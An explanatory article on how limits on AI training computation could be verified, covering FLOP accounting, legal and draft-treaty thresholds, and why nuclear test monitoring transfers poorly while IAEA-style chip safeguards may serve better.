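# Verifying a limit on AI training: why nuclear test detection does not carry over to data centers

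## What a limit on AI training restricts and what must be checked

A limit on AI training is a rule, in national law or in a treaty, that attaches consequences to training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. The consequence may be a duty to notify a regulator or, more severely, a ban. The European Union and California have rules of the milder kind. Bans exist only as drafts, mostly by researchers who think that sufficiently advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments may one day want to stop short of it. Rival governments would be unlikely to sign a ban unless each could check the other's compliance. The precedent of nuclear testing is of limited help because an explosion shakes the ground in other countries, whereas a training run uses electricity and gives off heat, as any busy data center does. What a verifier can do about this depends first on exactly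 what the rule counts.

### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A current AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those numbers. In outline, software trains a language model by giving the network a stretch of text, comparing its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual one, calculating how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusting the parameters slightly. It repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens. Developers call this first and usually largest stage pre-training. Post-training then adjusts the same parameters further, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, which does not change the parameters.

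Both activities run on AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison, though Nvidia now sells faster chips, and proposals express the speed of other chips in "H100-equivalents". An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or nearly 10¹⁵. Each such operation is a FLOP. At realistic speeds, a single H100 would need about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips into a cluster that works on one task. Meta used 16,384 for this model.

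Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early technical design for verifying rules on training, notes that chips in a training run must exchange far more data with one another than chips doing inference. He also notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, so nobody can tell the two apart by looking at the facility.

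### Why the proposals restrict computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans, would rather limit what a model can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why it limits the computation used in training instead. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained, so a limit on capabilities would take effect too late, after a dangerous model already exists. But a developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before starting it.

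Training computation is a decent but limited proxy for a model's capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the European Commission's research center, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs were associated with better next-token prediction. The relationship is much weaker for performance on any particular task, and post-training can add considerable skill with very little computation. The researchers still prefer computation to the alternatives because outsiders can check it without seeing a developer's secrets, and because it tracks cost, so the rule doesn't apply to small developers.

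The other reason is that chips are physical objects and very few firms can make the advanced ones, whereas data and algorithms are information and easy to copy. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe the supply chain in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories make all the logic dies, the computing part of an AI chip, though he says the number is hard to test. If it is even roughly right, a verifier could in principle count chips as they leave the factory, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

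A limit on computation works only under the two conditions given in *The Closing Window* (2026): training an advanced model must require large, monitored clusters, and the models that fit under the limit must not be dangerous. Both conditions depend on the current state of technology and could stop being true.

### Two ways to count a run

The amount of computation in a training run can be worked out from the model or from the machines. Starting from the model, the formula is

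training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Passing the error back, to find out how to shift each parameter, takes about four. Inference consists only of the forward pass, so about a third of the arithmetic in training is the same work that a chip does when it answers a user. If a model activates only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count. The formula leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but the error is small. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues.

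Starting from the machines, the formula is

training FLOP = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilization for language models at 20% to 60%.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization would take about 290 days. Together the chips perform 10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁸, operations per second, so the run takes about 25 million seconds. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days. On the original 10,000 chips, it would take about 585 days at 20% utilization and 195 days at 60%. A verifier who knows just how many chips a site has and how long they ran can therefore estimate the total computation only to within a factor of three.

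The formula can also be used in reverse to find the smallest cluster that could reach a limit in a given time, which is more useful for verification. Erben and colleagues think training runs are unlikely ever to last longer than a year. At 40% utilization, a developer needs about 8,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, about 800 for 10²⁵, and about 80 for 10²⁴. If the limit is ten times lower, a verifier has to account for clusters ten times smaller.

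The two formulas need different information. Developers tend to guard the number of parameters and the size of the training data as trade secrets, while chip counts and running times are less sensitive, and an outsider might be able to check them. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using the hardware formula as the main measure and reporting both results so that a regulator can compare them. The comparison is coarse, since earlier work they cite found that the two methods agree to within a factor of two when the analyst has to guess some of the inputs.

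A treaty would also have to define a FLOP, because chips can work with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving in length roughly doubles the operations per second. One older draft treaty, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, counts only 32-bit operations. MIRI's draft agreement, set out with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. The stricter wording seems right. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, so giving less weight to operations on shorter numbers would let a developer build nearly the same model under a lower official count.

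A limit must also define which computation counts toward the total. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, but exclude abandoned experiments and the computation other models used to write training text. The preamble to the EU's law, however, lists synthetic data among the things that count. Disagreements like this could change a total noticeably, and inspecting chips will not resolve them.

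### The thresholds in law and in draft treaties

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by activemind.legal, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless shown otherwise. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The article does not forbid the training. The Commission's *Article 51* page adds that it can also designate models on other criteria. *Beyond Training*, a survey from September 2026, still lists the 10²⁵ threshold as in force. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10²⁶, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

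MIRI's draft agreement goes much further and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, with inspectors physically present. The agreement caps post-training separately at 10²³ FLOP because the drafters want to stop people from substantially improving the many strong models that already have public copies. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated these numbers in May 2026.

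Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four specify a threshold. The four are MIRI's proposal, a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The values in the last column of the table come from the hardware formula at 40% utilization.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What follows above it | H100s needed to reach it in one year |
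|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, evaluation and other duties | 800 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties on the developer | 8,000 |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 1 |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10²⁴ | Ban | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Ban | 800 |
| *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | License | 800 |
| *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | Ban | 80,000 |

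For comparison, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives a training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, and estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. All three models exceed MIRI's cap, the two OpenAI models exceed the EU's threshold, and none reaches California's.

Some proposals limit the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a training run. MIRI's version would require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a facility that its government has declared. Chips belong to the same group if they share a site, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would fall under the rule.

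The two limits support each other. If every unregistered cluster is slow, a forbidden run on one of them takes impractically long. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming they run at full peak speed throughout. At 40% utilization, it would take about five years. But MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 chips are probably too small to monitor reliably. In August 2025 Scher was still describing a threshold of eight H100-equivalents, and by November the draft had doubled it to 16. The drafters call their numbers best guesses, which seems fair.

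### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep getting the same results with less computation by improving their algorithms and data. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 times to about 60 times. MIRI's drafters use 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, but according to MIRI's note on thresholds, newer data point to much faster progress. The rate is uncertain partly because of cost. Erben and colleagues describe efficiency experiments at the largest scales as prohibitively expensive.

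If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, a result that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. That is a drop from 8,000 H100s running for a year to about 900. A little over two years later, the same result will take less than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's ban. If the factor is 60 a year, the result will take only about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP after the first two years, or two or three H100s running for a year. No verification method could cope with that. It is hard to say how long such a rate could last, but the choice of estimate affects how long a treaty remains useful more than the choice between a limit of 10²⁴ and one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

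Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training computation for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold that once covered only a few leading models therefore comes to cover many. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10²⁵, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

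Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If a regulator wants to scrutinize the few most advanced models each year, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ for the EU for this reason. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also pushed for a higher number, to spare local firms. The Commission can change the figure by itself through a delegated act, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. If the purpose is to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's reach, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. *Keep the Future Human* would give an international agency the power to lower it.

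A falling limit makes the verifier's work harder. Scher and colleagues note that if training becomes 3 times more efficient each year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring also shrinks threefold each year, until ordinary consumer computers are large enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think that nobody should. They propose to slow this process by banning research that makes training more efficient and allowing only methods from an approved list in monitored runs. This is probably the most contentious part of their draft, and they admit to disliking it. Without some such restriction, though, a ban defined in FLOP would eventually stop working.

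Developers can also get around a threshold without any new discovery. *Beyond Training* lists four routes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, enlarging an already trained model, and spending more computation at inference, when the model works on a question. The last route is a problem for every regime in force, because they count training computation but not inference. Because of these routes, a model of the kind the limit was supposed to prevent could still exist even if a verifier were certain that nobody had exceeded the limit.

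### What the verifier has to find out

The verifier may be a government checking its own companies, or a state or treaty body checking another state. Checking another state is much harder. Shavit assumes an opponent that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply, and that may have help from a national intelligence service. Most methods in this field must work against that opponent, even though nearly all the operators being checked will be honest.

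Any verifier needs to know where the chips are, what they are doing, and whether there are sites it does not know about. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat locating chips and checking their use as separate goals, since a complete inventory does not show what the chips compute. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat the search for hidden capacity as a separate goal. Even a perfect record of activity at every declared site provides no evidence about undeclared sites.

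The verifier locates chips largely by following them from the factory, and uses registries and inspections to confirm that they stay where their owners say. It checks how they are used through what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The verifier adds up what the chips at a site could have computed, subtracts the work it has confirmed as lawful, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. For example, a site running 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would have to account for roughly 97% of the site's work before it could rule out a forbidden run there. Under a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have nothing to check unless the site was sharing a longer run with other sites, because the site could not have reached the limit alone in that time.

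Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for unknown sites to be the first part of verification to fail as thresholds come down. Halving the threshold cluster size makes an unknown site harder to distinguish from neighboring buildings, though known chips are no harder to monitor. Good tracking of new chips would help, since a hidden site has to obtain chips, but it would not help find chips that were already unaccounted for when tracking began.

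Few of the available tests answer any of these questions with certainty, so two measures of their accuracy matter. The detection rate is the share of real violations that a test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of lawful cases that it flags. Judging a test requires both rates, because a test that flags every data center has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Researchers can usually raise the detection rate by making a test more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms. If the verifier checks 1,000 lawful data centers, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about ten wrongly suspected operators each time it runs the test. Detection rates need even more caution, because researchers mostly measure them on facilities and workloads that nobody was trying to disguise, whereas Shavit's opponent would try to disguise them.

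## How nuclear tests are detected and why training runs cannot be caught that way

A verifier can do much of the work of detecting nuclear tests from abroad, without anyone's permission. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size. It is still not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States and China. The treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs a worldwide network of instruments called the International Monitoring System. In February 2026, the network had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 (CTBTO, 2026). It has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. A similar network for data centers would detect very little of use because of what the instruments record.

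### What the stations record

About three-quarters of Cold War tests took place underground. An underground explosion vaporizes rock and opens a cavity that can be tens or hundreds of meters across. *Fantasy physics for nuclear testers* (Cartlidge, 2014) explains that the blast crushes the rock next to the cavity, cracks and deforms the rock further out, and only squeezes the layer beyond that, which then springs back. This rebound sends seismic waves through the Earth, and seismometers thousands of kilometers away can detect them within minutes.

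The complete network will have 170 seismic stations. Fifty primary stations supply the data that the CTBTO uses routinely, and 120 auxiliary stations supply more when analysts need it. Some stations are arrays of up to 25 seismometers spread over a wide area. A distant signal reaches every seismometer in an array, but local noise differs between them, so adding the recordings makes the signal easier to detect. In theory, the gain grows with the square root of the number of seismometers, so an array of 16 can detect a signal four times weaker than a single seismometer can. Kitov (2026) notes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the real gain is smaller.

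The software registers a detection when the ratio of the average strength of ground motion over a short recent window to the average over a longer one passes a set level. Computers in Vienna then search for a place and time of origin that would explain the detections at several stations. The lag between the fast compressional waves and the slower shear waves gives the distance from a station, and data from several stations give the location. Analysts correct the computers' list and add missing events. According to Kitov, about 60% of the events in the final bulletin came from the computers' list.

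The other stations cover explosions in water and air, and check whether an explosion was nuclear:

- Eleven hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans. Some use microphones that hang 600 to 1,200 meters below the surface, since sound travels especially far at a depth of about a kilometer. Others use seismometers on islands.
- Sixty infrasound stations measure tiny changes in air pressure. Explosions in the atmosphere, or just below the ground, produce sound waves too low for people to hear.
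- Eighty radionuclide stations draw air through filters that trap radioactive particles, and 16 laboratories check suspicious samples. Half of the stations also capture radioactive xenon. A deeply buried explosion may release no particles, but xenon is a gas that reacts with almost nothing, so it can seep up through cracks in the rock.

Only the radioactive evidence shows that an explosion was nuclear. A large chemical blast can shake the ground in much the same way, but it does not produce xenon isotopes. Nuclear power plants release them too, but in a substantially different mix from that of a nuclear explosion.

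The system is cheap by arms control standards. According to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the CTBTO spent about $100 million on verification in 2020.

### How analysts identify a test

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions, whereas in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other. Explosions therefore tend to produce strong compressional waves and comparatively weak shear waves. Analysts also look at an event's depth and location, and at whether its waves resemble those of earlier tests or earthquakes at the same place.

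In February 2022, for example, an earthquake struck near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* describes how seismologists ruled out a test. They located the event about 25 kilometers northwest of the site's tunnels. Its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of China's past tests, and a reconstruction of the forces at the source showed almost none of the volume change that an explosion causes.

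When North Korea carried out a nuclear test on 12 February 2013, seismometers around the world recorded an event of magnitude 4.9 at 2:57 a.m. GMT. More than a thousand earthquakes of that size happen every year, but this event was in a part of East Asia with little seismic activity, and its waves did not look like those of an earthquake. North Korea's news agency confirmed the test shortly afterwards. Stations in Japan and Russia did not pick up radioactive noble gases from the explosion until nearly two months later, and after North Korea's 2009 test the monitoring network found no radioactive traces.

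Experts can disagree at first, even about a site they watch closely. After North Korea's sixth test, in 2017, instruments picked up two smaller tremors in the country on a single day. China's earthquake administration called one of them, of magnitude 3.4, a suspected explosion, while a South Korean official thought it was natural. The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'* reported that the CTBTO judged both events unlikely to be man-made because they resembled a collapse eight and a half minutes after the sixth test.

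Monitoring detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but North Korea announced them and had little reason to muffle them. The record is therefore weaker evidence that monitoring would detect a country trying to test in secret.

### Small explosions and the dispute of 1963

The CTBTO says its network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The seismologist Thorne Lay gave a more cautious rule of thumb in Science News' *If another country tested nuclear weapons, here's how we'd know*. He thinks seismologists can identify an underground explosion anywhere in the world down to about magnitude 4, or a kiloton. At established test sites, they can identify much smaller explosions by comparing them with the many earlier ones there.

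Below those levels, identification becomes harder than detection. Hutterer (2018), in *Reading Rumblings in the Earth*, an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that small explosions look more like earthquakes than large ones do. There are also many more small events to sort through, including mine blasts and other industrial activity.

The United States and the Soviet Union knew that seismology could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and this problem helped prevent a complete test ban in 1963. On-site inspections would settle some of the doubtful cases, but they would also give foreign inspectors a chance to spy. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the two sides came close to agreement. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. The article says both numbers were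 political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, not technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that would have required intrusive inspections.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

Seismology has improved much since 1963, but a recent accusation faced the same difficulty. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the test ban. DiNanno said that China had concealed its testing by decoupling, which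 means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy passes into the rock. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

At first, independent checks found no evidence of a test. On the day of the speech, the CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the date of the alleged test. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, reviewed public seismic data and found no sign of an explosive test near Lop Nur, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

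On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary at the State Department, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometers away. He saw very little possibility that it was anything other than a single explosion. The same day, the CTBTO confirmed that its network had picked up two very small events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone. Its published coordinates put the events nearly 60 kilometers apart, which fits poorly with a single explosion, although locations based on such weak signals may be far off.

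NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion. But an earthquake can look the same, particularly when only one station has a good recording, and NORSAR could not locate the source precisely. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that NORSAR could neither confirm nor deny a test.

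Even if the event was a test, the signal reveals little about its size. Dando estimated that a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT without a cavity to muffle the explosion, but the true yield could be hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with one. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarizes, the largest recorded reduction was by a factor of 70, for an explosion in a salt dome, and the expected reduction in hard rock is by a factor of 20 to 40. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. With a reduction of 20 to 40 times, an event that looked like 20 tons would have been an explosion of 400 to 800 tons. Kitov reports weaker muffling, by a factor of about 5 to 10, for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities. He also estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 20 meters in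 radius, which would be a large engineering project but one a nuclear power could probably manage.

Kitov reanalyzed the CTBTO network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method. His software searched for stretches that resembled the waves from 76 known events in the region, rather than for ground motion that rose above the noise. It found 30 events over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June, where the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed only one. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests open-pit mining and other industry rather than earthquakes. Kitov considered the bulletin's single event, at magnitude 3.87, too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test. Analysts have not reviewed the 30 automatic results, so some may be spurious. Even so, a verifier who adopted this method would have many more lawful events to explain.

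Other kinds of public evidence have not settled what happened. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, points out that a powerful conventional explosion, or an experiment that stops short of a chain reaction and is therefore legal, could have looked like a nuclear test. The United States may have secret intelligence that would settle the question, but Yeaw declined to say whether it does.

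The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases. If it were in force, 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's executive council could send inspectors to search for aftershocks, collapsed ground and radioactive gases, and to drill into a suspected cavity. But much of that evidence fades quickly, and the alleged test took place more than five years before the accusation. An inspection that found nothing would also leave room for doubt. Gordon Macleod, who designed the CTBTO's practice inspection in Jordan in 2014, told Cartlidge that proving that no test took place would be the really hard part, because the accuser can always say the inspectors looked in the wrong place.

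### Tests and training runs compared

Uncertainty remains about the June 2020 event even though its time is known to the second, it occurred at a known test site, and anyone qualified can study the recording. A verifier who suspected a forbidden training run would usually start with less information.

| Condition | Nuclear test | Training run above a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the forbidden act itself make the signal? | Yes. The explosion shakes the ground and creates radioactive isotopes. | No. Electricity use, heat and chip activity come from any heavy computing. |
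| Does the signal cross borders? | Yes. Seismic waves can travel thousands of kilometers, and gases drift with the wind. | Hardly. Satellites can see the building and some of its heat, but not the computation. |
| How long does it last? | An instant, with traces that fade over days to months. | Days to months, with possible pauses. |
| What lawful activity looks alike? | Earthquakes, mine blasts and collapses. Seismologists can tell most of them apart above about a kiloton. | Inference, smaller training runs, scientific computing and, from outside, cryptocurrency mining. |
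| Does the signal show the size of the violation? | Roughly, unless a cavity muffles the explosion. | No. At best it limits the total computation at a site, which may include many separate jobs. |

The most important difference is that a test ban prohibits the explosion itself, so proving that a nuclear explosion took place proves a violation. A compute limit allows a training run until its total computation passes a set amount. The chips perform the same operations at 99% of the limit as at 101%, so no sensor could detect the moment of violation, however close it was to the chips. The verifier needs a running total of the computation from the start of the run.

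Baker describes a nuclear precedent for this kind of limit. A treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, ratified in 1990, capped the yield of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers might have used to dig canals, for instance. For explosions close enough to the cap, the treaty allowed inspectors at the site with a local seismic network and electrical equipment for measuring the yield. The two countries also had to exchange data about the explosions. So although seismometers can record a nuclear explosion from the other side of the world, checking its yield against a cap could require measurements at the site. Checking a limit on training runs could require them too, and training runs produce no seismic signal.

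A verifier of a training limit can also learn less from outside the country. China could not have stopped the seismic waves from its nuclear tests from reaching Kazakhstan, but a data center operator controls most of what outsiders can learn about its computing, such as chip logs, network traffic and detailed power measurements. Foreign governments might obtain some of this information through spies or intercepted communications, but a treaty body could not count on that.

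Duration is the only condition that may make training runs easier to detect than nuclear tests. The CTBTO can report a test only after it has happened. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes most of a year, so a verifier has months to notice it and perhaps stop it. But a developer can pause the run, move it to another site, or divide it among several. A training run also has no single moment for which verifiers could compare records, as seismologists could for 9:18 UTC on 22 June 2020.

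A careful inventory of chips can set a firmer upper bound on the size of a training run than seismology can set on the size of an explosion. Setting off an explosion in a cavity can reduce its apparent yield by a factor of 20 or more. A chip cannot exceed its peak speed, so a verifier who knows which chips a site has, and for how long, also knows the most they could have computed. But this maximum covers only the chips in the inventory, and if it is above the limit, the verifier still has to find out how the work was divided.

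### Where the contrast is weaker

Nuclear monitoring also misses a large range of violations. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. A group of advisers to the CTBTO (2019) repeated this interpretation after earlier allegations of very small tests. But the monitoring network can identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Governments have accepted this gap partly because they think tests small enough to hide have limited military use. According to Cartlidge, the National Academies concluded in 2012 that a state could confidently hide only explosions below about a kiloton, which are too small for developing powerful or novel weapons.

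Liang's summary of the same National Academies report is less reassuring. Tests below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield devices. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its implosion designs and validate some untested ones. Still, the gap between what is forbidden and what can be detected does not seem large enough to make the ban pointless.

For a compute limit, the equivalent question is whether a training run small enough to hide would still be dangerous. The answer can change quickly because 10²⁴ FLOP can train a more capable model as algorithms improve, whereas the military value of a 500-tonne explosion is fairly stable from year to year. A gap in detection that governments could tolerate when they signed a treaty might therefore be intolerable three years later.

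The other complication is that the largest data centers are easy to see. War on the Rocks places AI training between two older cases that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have compared. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and are hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of thousands of chips is conspicuous, like a silo, but it has mixed uses, as a fermenter does, and can serve lawful research, commercial products and military programs.

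How much outside observation helps therefore depends on the limit. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP within a year takes 80,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide because of the building and power supply they need. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes 80, which fit in ten ordinary AI servers. Proposals with high limits can rely on outside observation much more than MIRI's can.

Observers who could see a data center from outside would still not know whether a training run there had broken the limit. Similarly, satellite images have shown new drilling and construction at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, for years. Other governments can use those images to decide where to look and to judge what China may be preparing for, but not to establish whether it has tested. Seismometers and air filters can supply some of the missing evidence for nuclear tests, whereas a verifier of training runs would have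 to get that evidence from inside the data center.

### What nuclear safeguards offer instead

The more useful precedent is the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which depends mainly on records and inspections. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The checks focus on uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. If inspectors can account for all of a country's material, none of it has gone into weapons. A similar system for AI would account for chips.

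In the procedure Baker describes, each state declares its nuclear facilities and how much material each one holds. Inspectors visit and check the declarations by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. They also compare the building with its declared design. Between visits, tamper-evident seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material. In 2022 the IAEA had about $150 million for all of its verification work.

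Inspectors take random samples rather than examining everything, and the samples are large enough to give a detection rate of 90% to 95% for the most sensitive material. If someone has tampered with one container in ten, checking 22 containers at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one, and checking 29 gives 95%. The same arithmetic works for chips. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips and has secretly removed 80, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP elsewhere in a year. An inspector who asked to see about 285 chips, chosen at random from the list, would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. These rates hold only if the inspector can recognize a substitute, which is why serial numbers and other identifiers that are hard to forge matter so much.

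The timing of inspections carries over less well. The IAEA visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that it can discover a diversion before the state can finish a weapon. For training, the interval would depend on the limit. Monthly visits would leave plenty of time to catch a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 10,000 H100s, but at 40% utilization the same chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Inspectors could not visit every large data center that often, so a low limit would require continuous records from on-site equipment.

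Baker judges the record favorably, with one large exception. He considers agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting the American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. As far as anyone knows, no state has even tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards, which began about 50 years ago.

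The exception is undeclared facilities. Standard safeguards covered the sites that states had declared, and Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret ones without the IAEA noticing. Part of Iraq's secret program operated in buildings next to declared facilities that inspectors were visiting. Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA concluded that a building in Syria had very likely been a secret reactor, but only several years after Israel bombed it.

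The gap was partly deliberate. According to the experts Baker cites, the negotiators assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret facilities, and that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle on their own. They also thought that governments would never accept inspectors who could go almost anywhere, and that the IAEA had no good way of searching. A compute treaty limited to declared data centers would rest on similar assumptions and have the same gap.

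After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated stronger agreements called Additional Protocols. They require states to declare more sites and activities, and they allow inspectors to take samples at almost any location. The IAEA still depends on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. Under these rules, it found particles of processed uranium at three suspected sites in Iran, and Iran struggled to explain them.

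That finding came from nearly the only real test the protocols have had. Baker identifies no other state that pursued nuclear weapons while under a protocol, so the absence of known failures may reflect a lack of attempts as much as good detection. A program that stayed secret would also be missing from the record. The IAEA is also slow to rule out secret activity. For 2021, it had not finished its evaluation for 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement.

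The Iranian case also depended on uranium particles, which stay on floors and walls, where an inspector can collect them with a cloth long after the work has stopped. A training run leaves only digital records and the finished model, which the operator can delete or move. A verifier who reaches a secret data center too late may find chips that the owner should have declared but no evidence of what they computed.

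Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI verification. He argues that two preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear verification has already handled. Engineers would need to develop affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing their users' secrets. Governments would need to start early with a limited system that has enough legal flexibility to expand when its gaps become apparent. He calls these tall orders. History seems to support the second well, since each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one.

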